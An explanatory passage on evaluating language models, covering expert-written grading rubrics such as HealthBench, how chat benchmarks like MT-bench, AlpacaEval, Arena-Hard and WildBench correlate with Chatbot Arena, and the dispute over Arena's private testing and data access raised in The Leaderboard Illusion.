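A checklist written by a model can leave out what an expert would consider essential. In rubric-based grading, experts on the subject write the criteria, and the judge model only decides whether an answer meets each one. For the question about blinks in a lifetime, a rubric might require an answer to state a rate per minute, multiply correctly, and reach a total between 200 and 600 million.

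OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench applies this on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. GPT-4.1 checks whether answers meet the criteria, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

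Doctors still have to judge what belongs on the list, and an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a harmful mistake that nobody anticipated. Writing the criteria also takes a lot of expert time, which grading by GPT-4 was supposed to save.

Researchers are trying to have models write the rubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites several systems that generate rubrics automatically, including one for medical answers, and two 2026 surveys of rubrics. It also cites work on rubrics in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the scores. A developer who uses similar rubrics for training and testing may mistake skill at satisfying the rubrics for general ability.

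Other evaluations from 2026, such as MKA and EUDAIMONIA, also narrow the judge's task to checking objective requirements or applying a single rule.

### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

The teams that built these chat benchmarks defended them mainly by showing that the benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did. The next table shows the correlations three teams reported.

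| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Dubois and colleagues | Li, Chiang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 80, with follow-ups | GPT-4 | – | 0.90 | – |
| AlpacaEval, with length control | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 0.98 (pairs), 0.95 (single answers) |

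Each team's comparison ranked its own benchmark first. This needn't be dishonest, because the teams used different sets of models, voting periods and correlation coefficients. Dubois and colleagues, for example, compared 38 models of very unequal strength, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with 20 leading models. But a difference of a few hundredths between benchmarks means little when the correlation for a single benchmark ranges from 0.89 to 0.98.

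The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper gives a correlation of 98.6%, not 93%. Li, Chiang and colleagues got the higher figure by comparing the benchmark with Arena votes on hard English prompts only, and correcting both for length and markdown. The choice of judge mattered even more. On the same answers, the plain correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

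A benchmark can also have a high correlation and still have serious faults. MT-bench reached 0.90 although it could not reliably separate most of the models. AlpacaEval reached 0.94 before the length correction, when asking a model for more detail could still raise its win rate substantially. Developers have gamed benchmarks of this kind by tuning models to whatever the judge or the voters reward.

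Dubois and colleagues called Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may notice the surface of an answer more than its accuracy. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized the site much more harshly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on two million votes and 243 models. Many of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use for training. When the researchers increased the amount of Arena data used to train a model,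 its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena, as the site is now called, disputed much of this. Its operators replied that the rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a model's score, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the time instead of 50%, so the effect could change the order of models with similar scores but not the whole ranking. The operators promised to mark some new scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes.

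Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9% of the votes, not 8.8%. But Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and they give another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The objection about selection is harder to dismiss. In April 2025, Arena acknowledged that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), so the rating did not apply to the model that people could download. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply to the paper did not address companies choosing their best private result. The later estimate of 11 points does address this, but it assumes that voters keep supplying fresh data on the published model.

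Arena also objected that the rise to 49.9% had occurred on Arena-Hard, which it called "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The objection to the experiment is fair, but it also weakens the case for Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the site and whose makers advertise its match with the site's rankings. The objection and the advertised match can both be right. Twenty models that nobody tuned for either test may rank in nearly the same order on both, and training on one test's kind of prompt may still raise a model's score on that test without making people prefer the model.

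A developer can use such a benchmark to predict cheaply how Arena's users would vote between two untuned versions of a chatbot. The prediction is least reliable when the versions are close in quality or the developer has trained on similar prompts, and it is weak evidence of whether the answers are true.
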